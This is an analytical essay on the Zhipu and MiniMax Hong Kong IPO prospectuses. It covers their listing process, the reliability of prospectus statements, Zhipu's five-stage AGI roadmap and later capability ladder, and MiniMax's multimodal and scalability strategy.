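# What the Zhipu and MiniMax Prospectuses Say About AGI, Company Culture and Risk

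## What the two filings are and how they should be read

Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese companies that develop large AI models. Both went public on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026, Zhipu on the 8th and MiniMax on the 9th. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised Zhipu, called Zhipu's listing the world's first by a developer of large AI models. Before selling shares, each company had to publish a prospectus, a legal document that describes its business, finances and risks to potential investors. Privately held AI developers publish little of this kind, so the two prospectuses give outsiders a rare view of what such companies say they want, whom they employ and what risks they warn of. They were also written to sell shares and to protect the sellers from lawsuits, and both purposes affect the wording.

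A few terms recur in both filings. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, though the two companies define it differently. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. A large language model (LLM) is a foundation model that learns mainly from text, while a multimodal model handles several kinds of data, such as text, images, sound and video. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, often by operating other software. Developers call a model open-source when they let anyone download and run it.

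### The two companies

Zhipu, whose legal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology and which trades abroad as Z.ai, grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019. It builds the GLM family of language models, along with models for images, video, speech, programming and agents. It calls its business "model-as-a-service" (MaaS), meaning that customers pay for access to the models themselves. In the first half of 2025, about 85% of revenue came from installing models on customers' own computer systems (on-premise deployment) rather than from cloud services. Most buyers are companies and public bodies. According to *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, a January 2026 article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, Zhipu made a preliminary filing for a mainland listing in April 2025 and then chose Hong Kong to reach more overseas investors.

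MiniMax is based in Shanghai and sells mostly to individuals. The company gives 2022 as its founding year, but *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* (Liu, 2025) gives December 2021. In the summary of its draft filing, MiniMax lists a family of language models, the video generator Hailuo AI, a speech tool, an agent application and the Open Platform, through which developers pay to use its models. It also runs an app called Talkie (Xingye in China), in which users talk with AI characters. In the first nine months of 2025, Talkie/Xingye brought in 35% of revenue and Hailuo AI 33%.

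China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) reported that by June 2026 both companies were preparing to sell shares in mainland China, in addition to their Hong Kong listings.

### From application to prospectus

A company seeking a Hong Kong listing first sends the exchange an application that includes a draft prospectus. MiniMax submitted its draft confidentially in June 2025, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Firms MiniMax, Zhipu Clear Hong Kong IPO Hearings* (2025). The exchange and the market regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission, question the company, which revises the draft in response. The application then goes to a hearing at the exchange. Zhipu passed its hearing on 16 December 2025 and MiniMax on 17 December.

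After the hearing, the applicant must publish its current draft. Zhipu did so on 19 December and MiniMax on 21 December. In these drafts, "[REDACTED]" replaces the price, the number of shares and other terms of the offer, but the accounts of the business, staff and risks remain readable. MiniMax warns in its *Post Hearing Information Pack*, the exchange's name for such a draft, that the contents may change materially or not reappear in the final document, and that nobody should base an investment decision on them. Knowledge Atlas Technology stated in an announcement on 19 December that the exchange had not approved its listing application and could still reject it.

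The last step is the final prospectus, which the company registers with Hong Kong's Registrar of Companies. Zhipu opened its public offer on 30 December. MiniMax's prospectus is dated 31 December, and in its formal notice of the offering, MiniMax told investors to consult the prospectus before deciding whether to buy. The Hong Kong public then had about a week, including New Year's Day, to read the final text and apply for shares.

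The company issues the prospectus, but other firms help write and check it. Hong Kong requires a sponsor, an investment bank that examines the applicant and brings it to the exchange. China International Capital Corporation (CICC) was Zhipu's only sponsor. It also sponsored MiniMax, together with UBS, according to TMTPost's *Chinese AI Firm MiniMax Seeks Up to HK$4.19 Billion* (2025). The law firm Linklaters acted for Zhipu, while Baker McKenzie (2026) acted for the sponsor and the underwriters, the banks that place the shares with investors. An accounting firm reports on the financial statements, and an industry consultant supplies market figures. Zhipu's consultant was Frost & Sullivan, and MiniMax's was China Insights Industry Consultancy (CIC). All of these firms could damage their reputations if a claim turns out to be false, but they aren't outside critics, because they earn their fees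 from the company or the offering.

The people who issue a document are responsible for false statements in it. The cover of MiniMax's draft carries the standard notice in which the exchange, the regulator and the Registrar decline all responsibility for the contents. Zhipu's directors accepted responsibility "collectively and individually" for the accuracy of their 19 December announcement. For the prospectus itself, Hong Kong's companies legislation also allows directors and others who authorise it to be prosecuted for untrue statements and made to compensate investors who bought shares relying on them. This gives them good reason to get dates, sums and headcounts right, but has much less effect on statements about vision, which nobody could prove untrue.

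### What Chapter 18C adds

The exchange's ordinary rules require an applicant to pass one of several financial tests, based on profit, revenue or cash flow. Zhipu and MiniMax both state that they could not pass any of them. They instead used Chapter 18C, a set of rules in force since 31 March 2023 (Charltons, *New HKEX Listing Regime for Specialist Technology Companies Launches 31 March 2023*). The chapter admits companies whose main business is developing and selling products based on certain advanced technologies, including AI, but imposes other conditions in return. An enquiry form from HKEX, the exchange's operator, lists the matters on which applicants commonly need guidance: a minimum market value, research spending, backing from independent "sophisticated" investors, and lock-ups (periods when key people may not sell their shares).

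These conditions influence what the filings say. In its draft, Zhipu uses a table to argue, category by category, that its models and agents belong to a permitted sector, and adds that its directors, its consultant and its sponsor all agree. An applicant under these rules also has to show that technology development is its main business. Zhipu describes itself as, at its core, a company of data scientists and engineers, which may well be accurate but also helps it qualify.

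Chapter 18C has two classes. A "Commercial Company" needs revenue of at least HK$250 million in its most recent financial year, and growth on the year before, according to a January 2026 chart from the accounting firm BDO (2026). A company below that threshold is "Pre-Commercial", and must warn investors of a higher risk of failure if it cannot find enough funding or revenue after listing. MiniMax applied as a Pre-Commercial Company even though it had about 1.8 million paying users in the first nine months of 2025. Its 2024 revenue was US$30.5 million, or about HK$238 million, which was about HK$12 million too low. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was US$53.4 million, which is above the threshold, but the test uses a full financial year.

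Zhipu's revenue in 2024 was RMB312.4 million, well over HK$300 million and more than double the year before. Its prospectus carries no Pre-Commercial warning, which places it in the Commercial class. The difference is visible even in the short names under which the shares trade. HKEX announced the first day of dealings in two notices, *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS* for Zhipu and *MINIMAX-WP* for MiniMax, and the final P marks a Pre-Commercial Company. (The W stands for weighted voting rights, an arrangement that gives MiniMax's founders more votes per share than other holders have.)

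### Figures, market data, promotion and warnings

A prospectus contains statements of very different reliability, often on the same page. The most reliable are the audited accounts, which cover 2022 to 2024 for both companies, plus the first six months of 2025 for Zhipu and the first nine for MiniMax. Other financial figures are unaudited, including the comparison figures for the same months of 2024 and Zhipu's estimate, based on internal management accounts, that its revenue grew by more than 60% in the third quarter of 2025. User numbers are less reliable still, because the company chooses what to count. MiniMax counts every registered account on its websites and every device on which someone has activated an app, and it acknowledges that one person may be counted several times.

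Market data come from a consultant the company hired. The data are not necessarily false, but the company has an interest in which market the consultant measures and how that market is defined. Zhipu's first place among China's "independent" developers, for instance, depends on a category that excludes the technology giants. A prospectus also sometimes omits the source of a figure. MiniMax attributes to CIC a forecast that the world market for foundation models will pass US$300 billion by 2030 when it discusses competition in its risk section, but gives the same forecast without a source in the opening lines of the summary.

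Promotional self-description is easier to recognise in adjectives, such as the "forward-thinking engineers" who founded MiniMax, than in the interpretation of a number. MiniMax reports that average spending per paying customer on its Open Platform fell over two years, and calls the trend "a positive indicator of the successful expansion of our user base". This is plausible, since paying customers rose from about 700 in 2024 to about 2,500 in the first nine months of 2025, and many of the new ones may be small. But lower prices could also explain the fall, and the company had no reason to dwell on that possibility in a summary for investors. Such passages are still useful evidence of what a company expected investors to find attractive.

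Risk factors are the passages most likely to mislead a reader interested in AI safety. A risk factor is a warning that some event could hurt the company. If the event happens, shareholders have a weaker complaint if the company had warned them about it. Adding a warning takes little effort, so lawyers have good reason to include remote dangers next to probable ones. Listing a risk therefore does not show that anyone at the company expects it. MiniMax says at the head of its own list that it is "not in a position to express a view on the likelihood" of any of the events it describes.

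Some of the wording appears in both filings. MiniMax's prospectus introduces the dangers of its technology with the phrase "Similar to many innovations" and mentions "potential misuse by third parties for inappropriate purposes or biased applications". Zhipu's has almost the same sentence, with "AI technologies" in place of "foundation model technologies". The two management teams are unlikely to have come up with those words independently, so the sentence is poor evidence of what either team believes about misuse.

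Risk factors are more informative when they report something that has already happened. MiniMax names the Hollywood studios that sued it in September 2025 and calculates a worst case in dollars, and Zhipu gives the date the United States put it under export restrictions. A reader can check the lawsuit and the date against court and government records. The choice of risks for a filing's summary is also somewhat informative, because someone decided that investors should see them early. Zhipu's full list of risks is long, but its summary identifies twelve as major, and the uncertainty of ever reaching AGI is third among them.

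### ChinaTalk's reading, and three errors in it

Soon after the listings, ChinaTalk published one of the fuller English-language readings of the prospectuses. The writer, who spent a few days with them, called them "gold mines of information" on the companies' finances, views of AI, internal culture and place in the Chinese industry. The article examines what each company sells, who buys it, where the computing power comes from, what each company means by AGI, and whether Chinese AI firms finance one another in circles as American ones do. It also uses details Zhipu disclosed about an unnamed large customer to conclude that the customer is almost certainly a regional branch of China Telecom.

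ChinaTalk points out that a company has an incentive to describe the future of AI in a way that suits its present products. It asks whether Zhipu and MiniMax insist that "the technology is the product" to justify research costs or to gain standing as leading laboratories, and rightly leaves the question open, because the claim could serve both purposes. Elsewhere the article is quicker to infer what a company believes from what its prospectus says, for example when it attributes Zhipu's business strategy to an "uncompromising worldview". The prospectus shows that Zhipu chose to present its strategy that way, but only other evidence could show whether the worldview came before the strategy.

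The article also contains slips that show up only when it is checked against the filings. ChinaTalk reports that Zhipu earned almost RMB18 million from on-premise work in Malaysia and Singapore, and RMB860,000 in the United States, in the first nine months of 2025. Both sums match the table in Zhipu's draft, but the table covers the six months to 30 June. The error may come from reading the two filings side by side, since MiniMax's accounts run to September. It affects estimates of how fast Zhipu was growing abroad, because the Southeast Asian sales average about RMB3 million a month over six months but only RMB2 million over nine. The article also says that Zhipu has done such work only in these three countries. Most of the work took place in mainland China, and even if the claim is limited to markets outside the mainland, the same table shows a small sum from Hong Kong in 2024.

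MiniMax reports that 212 million people had used its products between the launch of the first one and the end of September 2025. ChinaTalk mistakenly gives this as the number who used them in the first nine months of 2025, and compares it to the population of Brazil. The total consists of 115.4 million users at the end of 2024 and 96.9 million who joined in the next nine months. The mistake is easy to make because the heading in MiniMax's table reads "within each period", while the columns show running totals. An average of 27.6 million people used the products each month in 2025, about an eighth of the cumulative total.

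## Zhipu's five stages toward AGI

Zhipu defines AGI mainly by describing a route to it. In the prospectus, under the heading "How We Define AGI", the company concedes that the industry has no official standard, then sets out five stages through which it expects large language models to develop: pre-training, alignment and reasoning, self-learning, self-perception, and consciousness. ChinaTalk gives the same list and calls the prospectus "a surprisingly ideological document". Zhipu presents the stages twice, once in the account of its own business and once in an industry overview that relies on its consultant, Frost & Sullivan. The two versions differ mainly on the stages Zhipu does not claim to have reached.

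### From pre-training to consciousness

Zhipu says pre-training teaches machines to understand, write and speak human languages. The model learns to predict missing words in an enormous quantity of text, and in doing so picks up grammar and many facts. Zhipu's example is GLM-130B, which it released openly in 2022 and which has 130 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output.

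At this point, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In the alignment and reasoning stage, developers train it further to behave as people want and to reason and plan. Zhipu credits this stage with better safety and fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Its example is ChatGLM, its open-source chat model.

In the self-learning stage, machines "learn from what they thought and did" by criticising and reflecting on their own work. Zhipu also uses the word "rumination" for long stretches of thinking about an open-ended problem. The industry overview adds tool use, where the model calls on outside software or devices and completes tasks with many steps. The example is AutoGLM-Rumination, an agent from March 2025 that can alternate between thinking and acting for tens of minutes.

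Zhipu has no products for the remaining two stages. At the self-perception stage, machines work without human supervision and develop their own attitudes and emotions by observing and interpreting their own behaviour. At the consciousness stage, they become aware of their internal and external existence, "similar to human consciousness", a concept Zhipu notes is complex even for humans. The company says it is advancing towards both stages.

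The industry overview makes a much weaker claim, describing the machine's emotions as "simulated" and its consciousness as only some form of awareness of its own processes and surroundings. A chatbot can already write as though it were sad, so simulated emotion is a modest extension of what exists, whereas a machine that had emotions would be something new. An investor who read only the business section would see only the stronger claim.

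### Three human faculties

Zhipu also uses a simpler scheme to organise its products. In the summary of the draft filing, the company argues that teaching machines to think like humans requires three "core human faculties": deep thinking, cognition and tool use. Each faculty has its own family of models, all built on the GLM foundation models, whose flagship was then GLM-4.5.

Zhipu's deep-thinking models are GLM-Z1 and GLM-Z1-Rumination, which spend extra time on a problem before answering. Zhipu developed GLM-Z1 through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and further training on mathematics, coding and logic. It is meant for problems with a definite answer. The Rumination version is for open-ended questions and gathers outside information in several rounds as it thinks.

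Zhipu places its multimodal models under cognition. GLM-4.5V interprets images, CogView and CogVideoX generate pictures and video, and two others handle speech and live video calls. This use of the word is odd, since psychologists normally count reasoning as cognition too. Tool use covers the agents, chiefly AutoGLM, which operates a phone or computer through the same screens and buttons a person uses. AutoGLM-Rumination adds long thinking, and CoCo is an agent for office work.

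The scheme is a loose description of the mind. Zhipu lists GLM-Z1-Rumination under deep thinking, although it uses tools, and lists AutoGLM-Rumination, which runs on the same model, under tool use. Memory is not one of the three faculties, even though Zhipu's research aims include new memory mechanisms. Coding is not one either, and Zhipu puts its programming model, CodeGeeX, in a fourth category. Coding became the company's main source of revenue within eight months.

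### How the theory becomes a budget

Zhipu traces its strategy to its founding in 2019 "on the bold idea of pursuing innovation toward artificial general intelligence". If this is accurate, Zhipu had this aim before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and an investment boom made it fashionable. *Super intelligence*, a slide deck by Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, offers some support. It includes a diagram of a "cognitive" large model, labelled as a five-year plan begun in 2019. But the diagram also includes ChatGLM, a product of 2023, so Tang drew at least this version with hindsight.

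Zhipu's plans for its IPO proceeds reflect the same priority. Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reported that about 70% would pay for research on general-purpose models from 2026 to 2028. The prospectus puts this share at about HK$2.9 billion, with 10% each for the MaaS platform, for partnerships and investments, and for working capital. The research share is roughly RMB2.6 billion, which is large relative to Zhipu's revenue but less than the RMB3.2 billion it spent on research in 2025 alone.

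The AGI roadmap therefore also helps justify Zhipu's spending to investors. In the first half of 2025 Zhipu spent more than eight times its revenue on research, and over 70% of that research spending went on computing services. The company attributes its losses primarily to research. Investors who accept the roadmap can regard this spending as the price of reaching the next stage, while those who doubt that AGI is coming will see a business with very high costs. Zhipu also offers an argument that does not depend on AGI arriving. Customers in different industries need much the same core abilities, such as writing text, understanding images and producing code, so one improvement to the underlying model can serve all of them. The company also claims, without giving evidence, that commercial value grows "exponentially" as general ability improves.

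The research plan is mostly concrete. Zhipu wants new model architectures, longer context (the amount of material a model can take into account at once), cheaper training, and models that keep learning while in use. The plan returns to the upper stages only at the end, where Zhipu promises to push its models "to understand emotion and consciousness" so that it can build "a personalized, superintelligent assistant for everyone". Such an assistant would need only to understand consciousness, which is different from having it. TechNode's *Zhipu AI becomes the world's first public company centered on AGI* (2026) reports that on the day of the listing, Tang announced a new division called X-Lab to explore new architectures and "new cognitive paradigms". This suggests that the research aims were not written only for the prospectus, although the announcement did not commit Zhipu to any particular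 result.

### What Zhipu does not guarantee

In its risk factor on AGI, Zhipu writes that the industry widely expects continued research to lead to AGI eventually, and that it shares this belief. It then warns that it and its competitors may all fail to get there, because the breakthroughs still needed "may prove exceptionally difficult or unattainable". If AGI turns out to be impossible, or progress stalls, the commercial benefits may not justify the time and money spent. In a separate warning about research costs, Zhipu says it cannot guarantee that it will reach the self-perception and consciousness stages, or that its investment in AGI will bring the expected benefits "or recognition". Even if the research succeeds, it might struggle to sell the results.

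These warnings are more specific than most risk factors because Zhipu names the stages it may never reach. Like any risk factor, they also protect the company against shareholder complaints. ChinaTalk jokes that Zhipu also cannot guarantee that sentient machines would stay committed to maximising shareholder value. The AGI risk factor describes the danger that AGI will not arrive, but does not discuss what a machine with its own attitudes might do.

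### Do the stages measure anything?

Zhipu attaches no test, score or date to any of the stages. The company does report benchmark results. For example, it says GLM-4.5 averaged 63.2 across twelve benchmarks, where rival models scored between 46.3 and 65.0. But it never connects a benchmark to a stage. It names a product as evidence that it has reached a stage, and the reader has to accept that the product qualifies.

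The weakness matters most for self-learning, the highest stage Zhipu claims to have reached. AutoGLM-Rumination can criticise its own work and change course during a task, but Zhipu's own plans suggest that it could not yet learn from this to do the next task better. Zhipu lists "test-time and online learning" and "self-evolution" as future research, meant to let models continuously improve through self-learning and reflection. The company seems to have used "self-learning" for two abilities, and to have claimed the stage because its model had the easier one.

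An earlier version of the roadmap supports the same conclusion. QbitAI (2024), a Chinese technology outlet, published a talk by Zhang Fan, then Zhipu's chief operating officer, in which the company's five levels were language, complex problem-solving, tool use, self-learning and surpassing humans. In the prospectus a year later, Zhipu had merged tool use and self-learning into one stage, called "self-learning", and counted it as reached.

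| Position | Zhang Fan, December 2024 | Zhipu's prospectus, December 2025 | OpenAI's levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language | Pre-training | Conversation |
| 2 | Solving complex problems | Alignment and reasoning | Reasoning at doctoral level |
| 3 | Using tools | Self-learning | Agents that act for a user |
| 4 | Self-learning | Self-perception | Innovation without human help |
| 5 | Surpassing humans | Consciousness | Doing the work of a whole organisation |

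The last column lists levels from OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. Zhipu's operations chief endorsed them in June 2025, and in the prospectus Zhipu treats their resemblance to its own five stages as a sign that its scheme is useful and widely accepted. According to Frost & Sullivan, the industry's views on the path to AGI have largely converged.

In the lower half of the table, Zhipu's stages do resemble OpenAI's levels. Higher up, OpenAI's levels describe work that someone could inspect, such as a new invention or the output of a company, whereas Zhipu's describe an inner life. The industry overview narrows this gap by adding to the consciousness stage the ability to explore scientific laws, organise, and take part in complex social structures. In Zhang Fan's talk, exploring scientific laws belonged to "surpassing humans". So Zhipu kept much of its old top level under a new, more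 ambitious name.

OpenAI's levels are not precise either. "Doctoral level" is not a test, and an agent can act for a user well or badly. Still, a buyer or regulator could devise tests for them. In its research plan, Zhipu promises models that can "drive innovation" and work together as agents "in an organization", which is close to OpenAI's top two levels. The plan appears to follow OpenAI's levels more closely than Zhipu's own stages.

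### Consciousness as a stage of progress

In its industry overview, Zhipu supports the upper stages by comparing its sequence to human cognitive development, which it describes as moving from perception and language to reasoning, and then to self-awareness and abstract thought. That order is doubtful even for humans. An infant feels pain and hunger long before it can speak, and most children recognise themselves in a mirror by the age of two, well before they can reason about anything complicated. If some consciousness comes before language in people, human development is a poor reason to expect consciousness to come after reasoning in machines. Even if the order were right, a language model learns from text written by adults, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to develop in the same order as a child.

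"Consciousness" can also mean different things. One is subjective experience, such as what it feels like to be in pain or see red. Another is self-monitoring, such as noticing that an answer is probably wrong. Researchers can test self-monitoring by comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy, and it could plausibly improve as models do. There is no agreed test for experience. Prestes writes in *Pseudo-Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* that today's systems "remain far from any consensus notion of conscious artificial agents", despite their skill at long conversations and at correcting themselves. Zhipu's argument does not show that more self-monitoring would produce experience.

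The self-perception stage has a similar problem. Zhipu's description closely resembles self-perception theory, which the American psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s. Bem argued that people often infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, much as an outside observer would. For example, someone who notices that she always takes the stairs may conclude that she likes exercise. The theory explains how a person who already has a mental life comes to know it, but it gives no reason to think that a system without feelings would acquire them by reviewing its own behaviour.

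The vocabulary may have a more modest origin. Tang's slides place "unconscious" detection and "conscious" decision-making, both in quotation marks, in the same diagram as System 1 and System 2, psychologists' terms for fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Another slide illustrates reasoning in several steps with the task of naming the director of a film with scenes shot at a certain Los Angeles café. A system must first find the films shot there, and then the right director. In this context "conscious" means little more than deliberate. If the stage derives from this usage, Zhipu may have meant something engineers could build, although its phrase about awareness of one's "internal and external existence" goes well beyond deliberate thinking.

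The prospectus's industry overview also defines AGI without reference to consciousness, as AI that matches or surpasses human capabilities "across all cognitive tasks". A machine could meet that standard without experiencing anything, and it would then be AGI by this definition but fall short of the roadmap's last stage. MiniMax avoids this problem because it defines AGI by the range of human intellectual tasks a system can perform.

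Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has also defined AGI by behaviour. He has been more cautious about timing than the prospectus might suggest. In September 2025, three months before the filing, he doubted that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive by 2030. He told the founder of the Chinese investment site Xueqiu, in an interview reported in English in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, that the main bottleneck in AI changes over time. Many people once thought that better algorithms could lead straight to AGI, he recalled, but as models grew, they began to worry that the internet might not hold enough usable data. His account of progress, in which each solution exposes another shortage, fits poorly with a fixed series of stages that ends in consciousness.

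### The formula of March 2026

Less than three months after the listing, Zhipu had a new way of connecting AGI to its business. In its results for 2025, Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, the company introduced what it called a concise formula:

AGI commercial value = upper bound of intelligence × token consumption scale

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies commonly charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. The "upper bound of intelligence" is the most difficult work a model can do. Zhipu calls a breakthrough in this upper bound "the only physical first principle of this era" but does not define such a breakthrough. Token consumption is easy to count, but the upper bound has no unit, so nobody can calculate the product of the two.

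Zhipu argues that the upper bound of intelligence determines pricing power, and that token consumption determines the scale of the business. If intelligence stands in for price, the formula reduces to revenue equals price times quantity, which is true of any company that charges by the unit. Zhipu adds the claim that smarter models command higher prices. Its evidence is that it raised the price of its coding subscription by 30% in February 2026, and that demand still exceeded supply after an 83% increase in the price of model access. But Zhipu also reports a shortage of computing power since February. Prices tend to rise in a shortage whether or not the product has improved, so the increases do not show how much customers were paying for intelligence.

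Zhipu's tone also changed. In the prospectus, it compared AI to oil but said the supply of AI could be unlimited. In its March announcement, it described advanced intelligence as a scarce resource and argued that whoever controls the upper bound holds the pricing power. It also called itself a laboratory "driven by the faith in AGI". Zhipu had expressed the same belief in the prospectus, but had also warned there that AGI might be unattainable. The outlook section of the March announcement has no such warning.

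### The ladder of August 2026

In a July 2026 plan, described in The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*, Tang restated the theory as a path from perceptual intelligence (seeing and hearing) to cognitive intelligence (understanding and reasoning) and then to AGI. One goal is "fully self training", in which AI systems create new knowledge by working with and against each other. If that was still a goal in July 2026, the self-learning described in the prospectus was at most an early step toward it.

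In August, the company, by then renamed Z.AI Co., Ltd., restated the formula in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. It also set out a "capability ladder", which it says models can climb only in order: chat, coding, agent, co-work and autonomous AI. The ladder has no stage for self-perception or consciousness. At the top stage, a model pursues long-term objectives without human supervision. The prospectus also associated its upper stages with independence from supervision, but it included attitudes and emotions, which the ladder omits.

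The ladder is easier to test than the stages were, because Zhipu names an obstacle between each step and the next. To move from chat to coding, a model must produce results that someone can verify, since a program either runs or does not. An agent must also plan over a long task and recover from its errors. For co-work, the output must be good enough that a professional would rather review it than redo it. To reach autonomous AI, a model must be able to judge whether its own work is correct. Zhipu still sets no passing scores, but an outsider could at least count how often lawyers or programmers discard a model's work.

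Zhipu said it had finished with coding and was testing co-work in cybersecurity, while fields such as law were at an early stage. Its models' scores on an index by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis rose from 32 to 60 in about eleven months, which gives a rough measure of the "upper bound of intelligence". Zhipu also says that GLM-5.3 completed over 50% more coding tasks than GLM-5.2 in an evaluation the company built itself. Because the two models share an architecture and size, the comparison gives some indication of the value of the extra training, but less of how close the model is to finishing any task a customer might bring.

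The new document also weakens the formula it repeats. Zhipu points out that the same number of tokens can be worth vastly more when a model repairs a security flaw than when it makes small talk, and that the industry is moving from measuring token consumption to measuring success on long tasks and results for customers. The link between intelligence and price looks weaker too. Zhipu says GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August, outperforms GLM-5.2 at a tenth of the price. The price is lower because a new design made the model cheaper to run.

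Zhipu's sales shifted from installing models for customers to selling access online, which the company presents as a natural consequence of better models. It says every sharp rise in revenue followed an improvement in ability. This is consistent with its theory, but Zhipu also says it deliberately scaled back its on-premise licensing business, so part of the shift was a management decision.

Zhipu has changed its definition of AGI as well as its route there. It now equates AGI with "the sum total of human intelligence" rather than with what any one person can do, and expects it eventually to produce original knowledge comparable to the theory of relativity. This standard is higher than the prospectus's and easier to check publicly, since physicists can examine a new theory but nobody can examine a machine's awareness of itself. Zhipu leaves open whether autonomous AI, the highest stage, would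 already count as AGI. It gives rough market sizes for the stages, from about US$100 billion for chat to US$5 trillion for co-work, but warns that nobody has independently verified them. Zhipu now treats a model's ability to judge its own work as the last obstacle before autonomous AI, although the prospectus had included this ability under self-learning and counted it as reached.

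## How MiniMax describes general intelligence

MiniMax states its goal in one sentence and has no counterpart to Zhipu's five stages. In that sentence, which opens the summary of its draft filing, the company commits itself to pushing AI towards "performing the full range of human intellectual tasks", with learning, reasoning, planning, and generalizing knowledge across different domains as examples. The same sentence also introduces the chapters on the business, the company's history and its finances.

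Generalizing distinguishes general intelligence from ordinary software more than the other three abilities do. A chess program plans moves very well, but it cannot apply that skill to planning a product launch. The filing's industry overview similarly describes older AI as small models, each trained for one application. It calls foundation models the most promising path to general intelligence because one model can serve many uses.

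MiniMax commits only to moving "towards" general intelligence. It gives no date for reaching it and no test for whether it has been reached.

### A goal without the name AGI

MiniMax's goal closely matches the usual meaning of AGI, but the company does not use the term when it states the goal, describes its models or sets out its strategy. The filing's *Glossary of Technical Terms* defines common terms such as "app" and "freemium" but not AGI. MiniMax's industry overview again refers to "the full range of human intellectual tasks", whereas Zhipu's defines AGI.

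MiniMax does not explain the choice. AGI has no agreed definition, so a company that promises it to investors may later have to argue about whether it delivered. Describing tasks conveys much the same ambition and leaves less room for that dispute. MiniMax is less careful outside its listing documents. On its website, which now leads with a language model called M4, the company says it is committed to "realizing Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)".

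ChinaTalk finds MiniMax's goal "more obviously monetizable, and perhaps more modest and flexible" than Zhipu's. The goal is flexible, since almost any useful product performs some intellectual task. It is modest only compared with machine consciousness, because a system that could do all the intellectual work people do would transform most professions even if it were not conscious.

### The argument for multimodality

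MiniMax says it has worked on multimodal models "from day one" because "real-world human interaction is inherently multi-modal". People talk, watch and listen as well as read, so a model that handles only text misses a large part of human life. MiniMax concludes that a developer should build models for text, sound and video.

When MiniMax filed its prospectus, it had separate families of models for text, video and speech. MiniMax-M2, released in October 2025, is a language model for programming and agents. Hailuo-02 turns text or still images into video. Speech-02 reads text aloud and can imitate a voice from a recording without a transcript. Talkie/Xingye combines all three kinds of model, so that a character can write, speak and appear on screen.

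The argument is more convincing as a case for products than as a claim about intelligence. Talking with a companion that speaks is more like human conversation than exchanging text with one, and some advertisers need video. But MiniMax's stated goal concerns "intellectual tasks", while its reasoning concerns "interaction", and people can do some intellectual tasks, such as proving a theorem or drafting a contract, entirely in writing. To connect the two, MiniMax would have to show that learning from video or sound makes a model better at reasoning or planning.

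Video might teach a language model how objects fall and bodies move, which written descriptions convey poorly. MiniMax reports that its video model Hailuo-02 can show gymnasts and divers without distorting their bodies, which it says other models often fail to do. But the company presents this as a matter of picture quality and does not claim that its language model learned anything from it.

The company also cites high rankings for its text, video and speech models as evidence of a "systematic advantage" in its multimodal architecture. M2 ranked first among open-source models on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index when it came out, and Hailuo-02 ranked second in the firm's comparison of image-to-video models. These results show that MiniMax could build good models of different kinds, but not that the models helped one another. Showing that would require comparing a model trained on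 several kinds of data with a similar one trained on text alone.

The glossary defines a "multi-modal model suite" as "a collection of AI models" that process several kinds of data in an integrated way. A collection is easier to build than a single model that understands all those kinds of data together. MiniMax evidently saw the difference, since its strategy lists "dynamic multi-modal model integration" among the advances it still wanted to make.

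MiniMax has since moved some way in that direction. According to its *最新发布* ("latest releases"), a 2026 model called H3 can interpret text, images, video and audio together, and generates video with stereo sound. MiniMax announced the model's open release under the headline "Open General Intelligence". That headline overstates the result, because MiniMax calls H3 a "general-purpose video model" in the same announcement, and its clips last up to 15 seconds. H3 accepts many kinds of material, but this is a much narrower kind of generality than the range of human intellectual work. MiniMax still offers M4 as a separate language model.

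### Scalability as the route

MiniMax describes a way of running a company, rather than a sequence of abilities as Zhipu does. It calls scalability "pivotal" to its long-term goals. Scalability here roughly means the capacity to improve models and serve many more people without a matching rise in cost. MiniMax says this depends on original research, a sustainable business model and organizational efficiency.

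Much of the research therefore aims to make computation more efficient. M2 uses a "mixture of experts" design, which divides a model into many smaller networks and activates only a few for each token, or piece of text. M2 has about 230 billion parameters but uses only about 10 billion at a time. An earlier model, M1, relies largely on "linear attention". In the standard design, a model compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. With linear attention, the computation only doubles, which makes it practical to process very long documents. MiniMax also claims to use more than 75% of its chips' theoretical computing capacity when running models, compared with an industry average of 40–50%.

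MiniMax's business model is to choose products it can standardise and sell worldwide, and to earn money from subscriptions, advertising, in-app purchases and fees for model access. The company expects better models to attract users without much advertising. Organisational efficiency refers to a flat structure with project-based teams, which MiniMax says speeds up work on new models.

Together these are supposed to form a "self-reinforcing" cycle, in which better models bring in users and their payments fund further research. The filing offers some evidence that better models bring in users. MiniMax says it cut marketing by about 90% in the first nine months of 2025, yet its products averaged 27.6 million monthly users, up from 14.6 million a year earlier. Part of the increase came from Hailuo AI, which had barely launched in the earlier period.

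MiniMax's revenue did not yet cover its research. Research cost more than three times revenue in those nine months, down from about twenty times in 2023. Investors were still paying for most of it, and they continued to after the listing. Caixin's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Raises HK$16 Billion From Equity, Convertible Bond Sale* (2026) reported in July that the company would spend 80% of the new money on computing infrastructure and model research. That is about HK$12.8 billion, nearly five times what MiniMax had set aside for model research from its IPO.

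MiniMax also presents low cost as part of its purpose. In *SHF2026|Mars Xue*, Xue (2026), a vice president of the company, gave its slogan as "Intelligence with Everyone" and its goal as sharing intelligence with users around the world. If everyone is to have access, the price of running a model matters as well as its ability.

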